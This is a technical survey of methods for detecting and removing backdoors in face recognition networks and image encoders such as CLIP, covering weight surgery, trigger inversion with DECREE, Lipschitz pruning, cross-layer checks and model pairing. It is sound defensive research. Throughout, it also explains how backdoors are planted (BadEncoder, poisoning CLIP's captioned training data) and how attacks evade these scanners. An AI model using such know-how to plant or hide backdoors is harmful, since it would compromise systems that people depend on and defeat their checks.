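Backdoors with triggers have often been easier to find by gradient search, and Zhu, Tang and colleagues explain why in *Gradient Shaping*. For ten attacks on classifiers, they measured how much the trigger could change before it stopped working. In most cases, the classifier's output changed slowly around images with the trigger, so many imperfect copies of the trigger also worked, and a search only had to find one. This tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in a standard detector's performance across the ten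 attacks. A narrow, steep backdoor is harder to find because large search steps jump over it and small ones may get stuck elsewhere. An attacker can make a backdoor narrow without making it less effective.

Local sensitivity is an ambiguous sign of a trigger. Small edits to an image that already has the trigger may hardly move its embedding, so a defender who measured only those edits could mistake a tampered network for an unusually stable one.

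### Why clean networks fail the search too

Gradient search finds large divergence in nearly any ordinary network, because even clean networks have adversarial examples. Calculated changes to an image can affect its embedding far more than random noise of the same size. If a feature depends equally on all 76,800 input values and each value changes by a tiny amount with a random sign, the effects mostly cancel. Choosing the signs so that the effects add up typically changes the feature about 277 times as much, without changing any value by a larger amount.

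Face recognition networks can also be fooled without any tampering with the network. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists imperceptible noise as one of three main kinds of attack, alongside physical disguises and generated faces. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020) describes an attack that shifts facial landmarks and succeeded more than 98% of the time against leading networks.

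This is why, in step 3, the defender has to run the same search on clean networks, with the same starting photographs and number of steps. If the suspect network's embeddings diverge after much smaller edits than any clean network's do, the difference needs an explanation. In the altered face network, a search that starts from the target's photograph would need an edit only about half as large to turn the embedding by the same small angle.

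A convincing baseline needs many trusted networks. If the suspect is clean and was trained in the same way as k trusted networks, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is 1/(k + 1). The false-positive rate is therefore about 5% with 20 trusted networks, and lowering it to 1% requires 99 of them. FaceNet's two public sets of weights would make a poor baseline, since a clean third set would score higher than both about one time in three. The trusted networks must also resemble the suspect. A different architecture, a different collection of faces or training against adversarial examples could change the largest local sensitivity, so a high score might only show that the developer trained the network differently.

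*Lie Detector* (2025) adds a second test. It first searches for a pattern that works like a trigger, then fine-tunes the network on a tenth of the clean data and flags the network if the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20%. Further training on clean data tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so a large drop should distinguish one from the odd behaviour that clean networks also show. The researchers used 20 clean and 20 tampered networks for each attack. The test requires suitable data and a candidate trigger, and it would miss a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

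### Finding backdoors with Lipschitz bounds

Another approach estimates sensitivity from the weights alone, without using pairs of images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, applied it to the channels of an image classifier, each of which detects one kind of feature. They reasoned that a channel that detects a trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image. They calculated an upper bound on each channel's sensitivity by multiplying the largest singular value of its own weights by those of all the earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share the earlier layers, so only their own weights affect the comparison.

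To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues trained a network with a known trigger and measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. The channels that changed most usually had unusually high bounds. The method therefore removes every channel whose bound is more than a set number of standard deviations above its layer's average. With a limit of three standard deviations, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.67 percentage points. On the larger Tiny ImageNet collection, it reduced the success rate from 97.47% to 1.89% with a limit of five. The procedure took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and used no images.

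The method repairs a network without determining whether anyone tampered with it. A channel above the limit is weak evidence of tampering. If the values in a clean layer of 512 channels followed a normal distribution, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one was more than three standard deviations above the average. Removing one channel unnecessarily does little harm, but rejecting every network with a channel above the limit would mean rejecting many clean networks.

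Later tests of the repair gave mixed results. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tried it against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network. It left nine of them with a success rate below 10%, one at 49%, and two above 97%. On a set of 200 ImageNet categories, six of eight attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Both studies included these four attacks:

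| Trigger | Success after repair, CIFAR-10 (Zheng and colleagues) | Success after repair, CIFAR-10 (Xu and Koffas) | Success after repair, 200 ImageNet categories (Xu and Koffas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | 1.38% | 49.02% | 64.86% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 1.90% | 0.54% | 23.38% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.56% | 2.12% | 99.78% |
| Different trigger for each image | 9.88% | 0.74% | 84.49% |

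The result for the patch is surprising because the patch is the simplest of the four triggers. Xu and Koffas put the trigger into 5% of the training images, while Zheng and colleagues used 10% by default. But Zheng and colleagues also tried 5% and found a success rate of only 6.42% after the repair, so the difference probably has other causes as well. The method seems to depend on training details that a defender who downloads the network can't know.

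Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *BadCLIP* (2023) reports that the repair could not remove a backdoor from a model with paired image and text encoders without greatly reducing its accuracy. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that a network's filters don't form distinct tampered and clean groups, so there may be no good threshold for separating them. *BAN* (2024) criticizes the original work for not thoroughly explaining how one channel's sensitivity relates to the whole network's.

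*MARS* (2025) uses the same kind of bound to find tampered models instead of repairing them. It applies to federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model and send them to a central server. The server calculates a sensitivity score for the neurons in each copy, groups the copies by their scores, and looks for a group whose scores differ from the rest. Because every copy has the same architecture and starting point, the copies provide a baseline for comparison, which is hard to get for a single downloaded network. The method presumably works best when most participants are honest.

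None of these methods is likely to detect the altered face network. Weight surgery doesn't change the earlier channels. In the last layer, removing a direction never makes a vector longer, so it can't increase the largest singular value, and the bound for the whole network stays the same or falls. The magnification appears only when the program scales the shortened embeddings back to length one. That step has no weights to inspect, and its sensitivity is one divided by the embedding's length, so it grows without limit as the length approaches zero. Unless the defender can show that raw embeddings always stay above some positive length, a bound that included the scaling would be infinite for both clean and altered networks.

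## Checking face pairs against an earlier layer or a second model

A defender who checks photographs as they arrive doesn't have to guess whose face to test, because the attack only matters once the target's face reaches the system. The defender still needs something to compare the network's output with, which can come from an earlier layer or a different network.

### Comparing two layers of one network

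Weight surgery removes one direction from the output of a face network's last layer and leaves every earlier layer unchanged. Those earlier layers already separate people fairly well. Zehavi and colleagues found that each person's photographs form a cone in the inputs to FaceNet's last layer, as they do in the embeddings. If two photographs are close together just before the last layer and far apart just after it, someone may have altered that layer.

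Khan and colleagues turned this into a check on pairs of photographs:

1. Choose two layers: the final linear layer, which produces the embedding, and the last non-linear layer before it.
2. Compute the cosine distance between the two photographs at each layer. If h(x) is the list of numbers a layer outputs for photograph x, the distance is d = 1 − cos(h(x₁), h(x₂)).
3. Measure these distances for 64 pairs that show the same person and 64 pairs that show different people. Fit a normal distribution to each group at each layer, which gives four bell curves.
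4. For each new pair, find the height of the two curves at distance d, p_same and p_diff, and compute the relative likelihood ratio at each layer, R = p_diff / (p_same + p_diff). A value near 0 means the distance is typical of one person, and a value near 1 means it is typical of two.
5. Compute the gap between the layers, Δ = |R_final − R_earlier|, and flag the pair if Δ is at least a threshold γ.

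The height of a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

p(d) = exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The defender sets γ using only clean pairs, by choosing a false-positive rate and finding the value that only that share of the pairs reaches. The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the network, because the 128 pairs in step 3 can go through the suspect network itself. Their curves are nearly normal because weight surgery hardly changes other people's embeddings.

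The comparison works better with deeper layers. The layer that Khan and colleagues chose separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99% accuracy, the highest of FaceNet's non-linear layers. The check adds very little computation because the network already produces that layer's output.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has merged Anna and Ben, and Ben presents Anna's passport. All the numbers in this table are invented:

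| | Last non-linear layer | Final linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs: mean distance | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Different-person pairs: mean distance | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of each group | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance between Ben's face and Anna's passport photograph | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Height of the same-person curve | 0.006 | 3.5 |
| Height of the different-person curve | 3.7 | 0.000001 |
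| Relative likelihood ratio R | 0.998 | 0.0000003 |

The gap is 0.998, so a threshold of 0.98 flags the pair. In a clean network, the distance at the final layer would be about 0.95, both ratios would be close to 1, and the gap would be close to zero.

A gap this large occurs only when the two layers give clear and opposite results for a pair. If the pair's distance at the earlier layer falls midway between the two curves, the ratio there is 0.5 and the gap can't exceed 0.5. So a layer that misclassifies 1% of pairs can support a check with a false-positive rate far below 1%.

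### Results on 2,000 altered networks

Khan and colleagues tested the check on FaceNet with photographs from LFW. They merged one randomly chosen pair of people in each of 1,000 networks and shattered four randomly chosen people in each of another 1,000. For merged classes, recall was 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.001, 92.5% at 0.0001 and 88.9% at 0.000016. For shattered classes, it was 92.0% at 0.001 and 82.1% at 0.000016.

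Some of the missed pairs may be harmless, because weight surgery doesn't always work. In Zehavi and colleagues' most similar experiment, the altered network still gave the right answer for about 5% of merged pairs and 3% of shattered pairs. Failed surgery could explain most of the missed merged pairs, but probably not most of the missed shattered ones.

A false-positive rate that suits a passport gate may be too high for searching an archive, because a search compares each new face with many others. With 10,000 people in the archive, a rate of 0.0001 means an average of one false alarm per search. Setting the threshold for a rate this low also takes far more data than fitting the curves. Only one clean pair in 10,000 should reach the threshold, so the defender needs tens of thousands of clean pairs to set it accurately.

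The evidence so far covers one network design and one attack. The programme of HoTSoS (2026), a security research conference, lists the study as work in progress, meaning it may still be revised. Recall could also differ on the face networks where Bowditch and colleagues found that weight surgery works less well.

### Why shattered people and look-alikes are harder

Khan and colleagues found that the angles between a shattered person's photographs vary widely, and some are too small to produce a large gap. Suppose two photographs of a shattered person are 0.32 apart at the earlier layer and 0.69 apart at the final one. On the invented curves above, these distances give ratios of 0.001 and 0.917, a gap of 0.916. A system with a matching threshold of 0.65 rejects the match, as the attacker wants, but the check misses the pair because the gap is below 0.98.

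The experiments probably exaggerate the difference between the two attacks. Each shattered network had four targets while each merged network had one pair, and the check gets worse as the number of targets rises.

The earlier-layer check can miss a merger of two people who look alike. Khan and colleagues note that a merger of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson is easy to catch because the earlier layer separates them clearly. If Ben looked enough like Anna that their photographs were only 0.52 apart at that layer, the ratio there would be 0.69. The gap would be no larger, and the check would miss the merger. Even a clean FaceNet makes more mistakes on look-alikes. This weakness matters because an impostor who also has to get past a human guard would choose the passport of someone who looks similar.

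When the check flags a pair, the defender also learns whose photographs to investigate, which the rank check doesn't reveal. But the check can't show that a network is untampered before deployment, and it can't detect tampering until an affected pair arrives.

### Tampering with the earlier layers

Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant of weight surgery that passes the rank check, but it still changes only the last layer. It replaces the missing direction with a combination of that layer's inputs that carries almost no information about the target. The target's photographs still form a cone just before the last layer and scatter after it, so the cross-layer check should catch this variant too.

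Comparing with an earlier layer can't catch an attacker who makes that layer wrong in the same way. If Anna's and Ben's photographs are already close together before the last layer, both ratios are near zero and so is the gap. Poisoned training data can have this effect, because training normally adjusts all the layers together. The defender then needs something outside the network to compare with.

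*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (Unnervik and Marcel, 2022) compares a suspect network's weights with those of clean networks. Clean training runs end with different weights, but the researchers expected the weights to follow a common statistical pattern that a backdoor would disturb. They treated FaceNet's last weight matrix as 1,792 columns of 512 numbers and compressed each column to 76 numbers, which kept 95% of the variation. They then fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the columns from 18 clean networks. They classified a suspect network as tampered if its columns were very improbable under this mixture.

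The method was tested on 12 other clean networks and 22 with backdoors. Each backdoor made the network mistake one person for another when a digital pattern, such as a flower, covered part of the face. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but a threshold that makes no errors on 12 clean networks could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 22%.

In that experiment, training had changed only the last layers. In *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) also trained the last convolutional layer and used a different training objective. He fitted the mixtures to 135 clean networks and tested them on 58 clean and 18 backdoored ones. He measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for perfect separation and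 0.5 for guessing.

The result was between 0.45 and 0.78, depending on the layer and how Unnervik divided its weights. On the last linear layer, where the earlier test had been perfect, it was 0.55 or 0.57. He suspects that when training can change more layers, the effects of a backdoor spread out and become harder to find in any one layer. He also suggests that the compression may discard the numbers that would reveal the backdoor. Even where the method works, the defender needs the clean training data and enough computing power to train many networks.

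### Translating one network's embeddings into another's

Comparing the outputs of two networks avoids having to find the altered weights. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) run every photograph through two face networks, preferably from different suppliers. Neither network has to be clean, as long as they don't have the same backdoor.

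The two embeddings aren't directly comparable, because each network arranges faces in its own space and may use a different number of dimensions. The researchers therefore train a translator, a single linear layer that converts an embedding e from one network into the other's space:

e′ = We + c

Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector c to maximize the cosine between e′ and the other network's embedding of the same photograph. Such a simple translator can work because different face networks' embeddings are often close to linear transformations of one another, as earlier research found. The researchers trained their translator on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of about 70,000 face photographs without names. About 13,000 photographs were enough, and training took seconds on one consumer graphics card.

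In use, the detector computes an agreement score, the cosine between the translated embedding and the other network's own embedding, and raises an alarm if the score is low. For example, suppose the translator rotates every two-dimensional embedding by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For an ordinary photograph of Ben, the first network outputs (3, 4), which becomes (−4, 3). The second network also outputs (−4, 3), so the score is 1. Now suppose Ben wears a pattern that makes the first network mistake him for someone else and output (4, −3), which becomes (3, 4). The second network still outputs (−4, 3), so the score drops to 0.

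This check works on one photograph at a time, so it doesn't need a second picture of the same person. Because it needs only the embeddings, a customer could use it on networks that suppliers run on their own servers.

### How well model pairing worked

Unnervik and colleagues trained FaceNets to mistake one randomly chosen person for another when a pattern was on the face. The pattern was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small white square in the middle of the face. They kept only networks that scored at least 80% on overall accuracy, on recognizing each of the two people without the pattern, and on the attack. This left 23 networks with the large pattern and six with the small one. They paired these with each other, with clean FaceNets, and with InsightFace, a publicly available network of a different design trained on different data.

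They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean photographs would fall below it. The table shows the share of attack photographs that each pair then flagged, with ranges covering both patterns and both directions of translation:

| Networks in the pair | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet and clean FaceNet | 53–86% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
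| Backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace | 9–24% | 51–68% | 87–98% |
| Two FaceNets with different backdoors | 23–57% | 69–88% | 96–98% |

The best recall in the table requires stopping one honest traveller in 20, which few busy sites could accept. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, FaceNet and InsightFace together miss at least three-quarters of attacks. Khan and colleagues' check does much better at the same rate, but they assume that the attacker changed only the last layer, which makes the problem easier.

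The real false-positive rate may also be higher than the rate the threshold was set for. With the threshold set for 5%, pairs of networks without backdoors flagged between 13% and 31% of photographs with a pattern. With it set for 1%, they flagged at most 4.2%. Covering part of a face can make clean networks disagree, and these photographs came from a different collection than the ones used to set the threshold.

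Some of the missed attacks came from weak backdoors. The small pattern worked only 39% of the time on average before the researchers discarded the failures, and some of the remaining networks moved the attacker's embedding only part of the way to the victim's. Unnervik and colleagues expect a better backdoor to be easier to detect, because it moves the embedding further from where the other network puts it. They simulated a perfect backdoor by giving the two networks photographs of different people, and the scores were fairly well separated from normal ones. An attacker might therefore prefer a backdoor that moves the embedding just far enough to produce a match.

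The researchers tested only backdoors with triggers, but the geometry suggests that pairing could also detect weight surgery. Suppose the translation is perfect except that it can't restore the removed direction. An embedding at an angle φ from that direction then scores sin φ. For a shattered person's photograph 30 degrees away, the score drops from 1 to 0.5, while a typical bystander's stays above 0.99. A merged person's photograph is typically about 52 degrees from the removed direction and would score 0.79, a drop that could be hard to distinguish from ordinary translation error. Pairing should therefore detect shattering more easily than merging, the reverse of the cross-layer check.

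### When both networks share a flaw

If both networks have the same backdoor, the comparison misses it. When the attacker wears the pattern, both networks output the victim's embedding, so the translated embeddings agree and the score is high. This requires the attacker, the victim and the pattern to be the same in both networks. If any of them differs, only one network makes this mistake and the score should fall.

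Buying from two suppliers makes a shared backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. Someone who poisons a public collection of faces could plant the same backdoor in every network trained on it, without access to any supplier, so the defender has to ask where the training data came from as well as who sold the network. Using networks trained on different data should reduce this risk, but in the table, a backdoored FaceNet was easiest to catch when its partner was a clean FaceNet trained on the same collection. Similar networks probably agree more closely on ordinary photographs, which makes an unusual disagreement easier to notice, but they are also more likely to share a flaw.

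A low score doesn't show which of the two networks is wrong. Unnervik and colleagues suggest adding more networks to identify it, though each one has to process every photograph. With three networks, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in all three to avoid any disagreement, but planting it in two can still make the clean network look faulty.

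## Scanning an image encoder for a patch that makes unrelated images look alike

If a backdoor has a trigger, the same trigger usually works on any image. A defender vetting an encoder before deployment can therefore try to reconstruct the trigger from the encoder's weights and a few ordinary pictures, without waiting for an affected photograph to arrive or knowing what the attacker wants.

### How an attacker ties a patch to a target

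In 2021 Jia and colleagues described BadEncoder, the first backdoor attack on encoders trained without labels. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images, a small patch, and one or more pictures of a target, such as a stop sign. The attacker then trains the encoder further with three aims. Any image with the patch should get nearly the same embedding as the target. The target should keep its original embedding, so that classifiers built later still label it correctly. Images without the patch should also keep theirs, so that accuracy hardly changes.

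The attacker does not need to modify the classifier. If a company uses its own clean data to train a traffic-sign classifier on the altered encoder, the classifier learns to label embeddings in a certain region as "stop sign", and the encoder maps images with the patch to that region. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for German traffic signs, 99% of the images with the patch received the attacker's chosen label. An attacker can also alter one encoder to respond to several patches, each with a different target.

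In a tampered encoder, Feng and colleagues measured average similarities between images of 0.24 without the patch and 0.99 with it, which correspond to angles of 76 and 8 degrees. In a clean encoder, the patch narrows the angle only from 77 degrees to 73. The tampered encoder places all the stamped images close to the target, which is a picture much like any other. An image and its stamped copy should therefore be about as similar as two unrelated images, with a cosine of roughly 0.24 and an angle of about 76 degrees, though they differ only in one corner.

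Collapse is the harder of the two signs to produce by accident, because one small patch has to give hundreds of unrelated images almost the same embedding.

### Reconstructing the patch

Defenders of image classifiers already had a technique called trigger inversion, which adjusts a pattern until it has the effect of a backdoor. It takes each of the classifier's labels in turn and looks for a small pattern that sends every image to that label. An encoder has no labels to go through. DECREE, the scanner that Feng and colleagues built, instead looks for a pattern that sends every image to the same place, wherever that is. It works as follows:

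1. Take a set of ordinary images, and start with a random pattern t and a random mask m. The pattern has a colour for every pixel. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original the pattern replaces.
2. Stamp each image x with the pattern: x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.
3. Compute the embeddings of a batch of stamped images and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.
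4. Calculate how each number in the mask and the pattern affects that average, and change all of them slightly. Repeat until the mask is as small as it can be while the average stays above 0.99.
5. Divide the size of the mask by the largest size possible for an image of those dimensions. Flag the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

(The stamping formula in the original paper has m and 1 − m the other way round, but the search shrinks the part of the image that the pattern replaces.)

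The average in step 3 has a simple geometric meaning. If u₁, …, u_N are the embeddings of N stamped images, each scaled to length one, then

(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q (uₚ · u_q) = ‖(1/N) Σₚ uₚ‖²

The average similarity is the squared length of the mean embedding. The mean is short when the embeddings point in many directions, because they largely cancel out, and it has length one when they coincide. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have the mean (0.7, 0.7), whose squared length is 0.98, so the two embeddings would have to be slightly closer together to pass 0.99. The formula also lets a program add up 128 embeddings instead of comparing 16,384 pairs.

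For step 5, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the largest mask has size 3,072. In one example, the attacker's trigger was a white 10-by-10-pixel square of size 300, or 9.8% of the maximum. DECREE reconstructed a trigger of size 144, or 4.7%, mostly in the same corner as the real one. On a clean encoder of the same design, the smallest pattern it found had size 473, or 15.4%, and was scattered over the whole image. The reconstructed trigger can be smaller than the planted one because the encoder learns to react to only part of it. When the planted square covered 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's size was still only 4.9% of the maximum.

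Clean encoders also have patterns of this kind, so the check depends entirely on the patterns' size. In the examples that Feng and colleagues show, the patterns take up 11% to 19% of the maximum for clean encoders and 4% to 6% for tampered ones. A threshold of 10% separates the two groups, but the value for a clean encoder trained on ImageNet was 11.1%, only 1.1 percentage points above the threshold.

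### Why the search is feasible, and what it assumes

There are about 10⁷²⁵ ways to colour a square of 10 by 10 pixels and place it on a CIFAR-10 image, so a defender can't try them all. DECREE instead uses the gradient to adjust 4,096 numbers at once (1,024 in the mask and 3,072 in the pattern). The mask can take fractional values, so a patch can move gradually by fading out at one spot and in at another, whereas a solid square would have to jump.

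Gradient search also needs imperfect copies of the patch to have some effect. Zhu and colleagues found that imperfect copies of a trigger often work on classifiers, and the same seems to be true of encoders. A faint or incomplete copy of the patch already pulls embeddings towards the target, so the gradient can guide the search, which it mostly can't do when searching for a shattered person.

DECREE only works on backdoors triggered by one small, fixed pattern that brings the embeddings of almost every image close together. A network altered by weight surgery has no such pattern, because the attack works on ordinary photographs of its targets, so DECREE should find nothing unusual. The defender also needs the encoder's weights to calculate gradients, which rules out an encoder that a supplier runs on its own servers. Triggers made of words need a different search, because a word can't be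 changed by a small amount.

DECREE needs much less data. The defender doesn't need labels, a picture of the target, or knowledge of what the encoder will be used for. The reference images don't have to come from the training data either, because the patch has to overpower any image it is placed on. To test this, Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with pictures from STL-10, another collection of labelled photographs. The clean and tampered encoders separated as clearly as before. This is a fairly easy test, since nine of the ten categories in STL-10 also appear in CIFAR-10. Their results on CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, are stronger evidence, because OpenAI has not released those pictures. The number of images also hardly mattered. The average size of the reconstructed trigger was 3.7% with 1,000 images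 and 3.4% with 50.

### Results on 444 encoders

The main test covered 111 clean encoders and 333 tampered ones. The attackers' targets were a "priority" traffic sign, the house number "one" and a truck. For some of the CLIP encoders the target was a set of sentences, such as "a photo of a truck", instead of a picture.

| Training data and design | Kind of target | Clean encoders wrongly flagged | Tampered encoders flagged |
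|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Picture | 2 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | Picture | 0 of 30 | 90 of 90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Picture | 0 of 15 | 45 of 45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Picture | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Picture | 0 of 12 | 36 of 36 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 | Sentences | 0 of 12 | 33 of 36 |

Overall, recall was 99.1% and the false-positive rate was 1.8%. Accuracy for the three targets was 99.1%, 97.7% and 99.1%. Because the test included only 111 clean encoders, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Both false alarms came from the smallest of the three designs.

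All three misses were encoders whose target sentences contained the word "one". Feng and colleagues think sentence targets are harder to detect because there are several of them, with slightly different embeddings, so the embeddings of the stamped images don't cluster as tightly. A somewhat higher threshold would have caught these three without flagging any clean CLIP encoder. But a defender has to know in advance which threshold suits each design, and the same higher threshold could flag more of the encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

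The backdoors in the tampered encoders were also all strong. The researchers kept an encoder with a picture as its target only if the attack worked at least 99% of the time. A scan for tight collapse does best on such encoders, and its recall is probably lower for weaker backdoors. When they tried DECREE on an encoder poisoned through its training data, where the attack worked less than 10% of the time, the smallest pattern took up about 23% of the maximum and the scan missed the backdoor. Such a weak attack is less of a threat, though it might still be useful to someone who can retry.

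In the researchers' tests, scanning a CIFAR-10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. This is fast enough for a company to check every encoder it considers downloading.

### Scanning a classifier instead of the encoder

A defender could also build a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier with existing tools. For each label, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest patch that makes the classifier predict that label, and it flags the classifier if one label's patch is much smaller than the rest. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find any that push the classifier strongly towards one label, reconstructs a trigger from them, and measures how often the trigger works.

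Feng and colleagues tried both on a single tampered encoder whose target was a picture of the house number "one". They built three classifiers on it, and only the first had the target among its categories:

| Task of the classifier | Contains the target | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects and animals | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
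| Traffic signs | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

A company that checked its traffic-sign classifier would have found no sign of tampering, and might then have used the same encoder to read house numbers. To be safe, it would have to guess the attacker's target and build a classifier that includes it.

The two misses are a little surprising because the stamped images all have nearly the same embedding. A classifier gives identical embeddings the same label, so the patch should still make it label most images as the same traffic sign. Perhaps the target's embedding belongs to none of the categories and lies close to the border between several. The classifier would then favor its chosen label only weakly, and no label's patch would stand out from the others.

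Having the target among the categories may not be enough, either. Neural Cleanse passed its alarm level only narrowly in the first row of the table, and Jia and colleagues reported that it failed to detect the tampered classifiers in their own experiments. They also adapted MNTD, which trains a second network to tell clean models from tampered ones, to scan encoders directly, but its accuracy was low. MNTD used this way needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 tampered encoders to learn from. Producing one tampered encoder can take 48 hours, and at that rate, producing all 2,048 one after another would take about 11 years.

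Scanning a classifier is also slower. In Feng and colleagues' timing test, training the classifier took about an hour, and scanning it took another 2 to 10 minutes.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

DECREE measures how much of the image a trigger replaces, so a faint pattern spread over the whole image could count as large. Suppose an attacker blends each image with a fixed noise pattern, using 80% image and 20% noise. An exact reconstruction of the trigger would have a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel, which gives a size of 20% of the maximum, twice the threshold. Feng and colleagues missed an attack of this general kind, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. The smallest pattern they found was about 23% of the maximum.

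At the time, they didn't regard this as a serious gap. They tried two other image-wide triggers on encoders, a slight warping and a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the attacks worked only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten categories.

That has changed. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), image-wide triggers worked on CLIP more than 90% of the time. DECREE turned out to handle some of them better than the argument about size would suggest. The sizes of the patterns it reconstructed from two versions of CLIP were:

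| Encoder | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| Small patch of noise | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Noise mixed into the whole image | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 9.2% | 4.4% |

All six tampered encoders fall below 10%, although the warped one in the first column only just does. No mask and pattern can reproduce a warp exactly, since a warp moves pixels instead of replacing them. The encoders had presumably learned to react to something simpler that always accompanies the trigger, and a small patch could imitate that. The clean values also differ by a factor of two between the versions, so it makes sense to compare a suspect encoder with a clean one of the same design, as these researchers did, rather than use one threshold for all encoders.

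A reconstructed trigger can also help repair the encoder. The same researchers trained the tampered encoder further on images stamped with the reconstructed patch, then subtracted the resulting change from its weights. For the small patch on the smaller CLIP, this cut the real trigger's success rate from 84.5% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 61.7% to 60.3%. The repair worked almost as well against the image-wide triggers, though accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. This is good evidence that DECREE had found the planted backdoor, or something closely tied to it, rather than some other weakness.

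With another trigger, a faint pattern of waves across the image, the search was more misleading. The attacker had tied the waves to the label "banana", but images with the reconstructed patch were classified as "television", even by the clean CLIP. DECREE had apparently found a weakness that predated the tampering. The researchers identified the true target only by comparing how strongly the clean and tampered encoders favoured each label, which requires a clean copy of the encoder.

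### How DECREE compares with later methods

Feng and colleagues expected that evading their scan, DECREE, would make an attack less effective. They trained an encoder that evaded it, and the attack's success rate dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%. Later attacks keep the embeddings of stamped images similar to those of ordinary images and still work most of the time, and DECREE tends to miss them.

In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) tested DECREE against five attacks. It flagged encoders tampered with by BadEncoder and by an attack that poisons the captioned images CLIP trains on. It missed an attack designed to preserve the normal spread of embeddings. The researchers considered it inapplicable to two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, including BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger for the chosen target. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* lists BadCLIP as a backdoor that DECREE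 fails to detect.

The same comparison contains much worse figures for DECREE, which are easy to misread because they measure a task it was not designed for. Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to judge one image at a time, so they adapted DECREE by comparing the pixels of each image with the reconstructed trigger. The area under the curve was between 0.34 and 0.36, worse than guessing, even for the two attacks where DECREE had correctly flagged the encoder. A reconstructed trigger can work as well as the real one without looking much like it, so comparing pixels is a poor way to use it.

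*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also scored DECREE on single images, against seven attacks. It used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for guessing when half the images are stamped. DECREE scored 0.95 on the attack that poisons CLIP's captioned pictures, between 0.60 and 0.78 on three others, and between 0.47 and 0.49 on the remaining three. One of those three was BadEncoder, where DECREE flagged only 0.1% of the stamped images, although it had detected that attack almost perfectly when scanning whole encoders. These scores are useful for judging DECREE as a filter for incoming images, but they are weak evidence of how well it would vet a downloaded encoder.

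Newer scanners are no longer limited to triggers that are small patches. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that a search that penalises the number of changed pixels will push a few pixels to extreme values, so it can't reconstruct a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Such a search may also find a pattern that works on clean models, which leads to false alarms. Their own search lets the pattern cover the whole image but allows no colour value to change by more than 4 on a scale of 255. It tries each of 50 candidate labels in turn, using 1,000 unlabelled pictures that show none of them, and looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach.

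On CLIP models that a contractor had adapted to a customer's task, CLIP-Inspector achieved an area under the curve of 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, but the design of the experiment suggests that 40 of them were tampered with, in which case calling every model tampered would have been right 80% of the time.

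The default alarm level also looks low. The method raises an alarm if any label's score is at least two standard deviations above the average. If the scores of 50 labels followed a normal distribution, about two in three clean models would set off the alarm by chance. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the level using models known to be clean or tampered, if the defender has any.

Patterns that clean models share are a problem for text as well. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted trigger inversion to text encoders and found features in OpenAI's clean CLIP that act like a backdoor.

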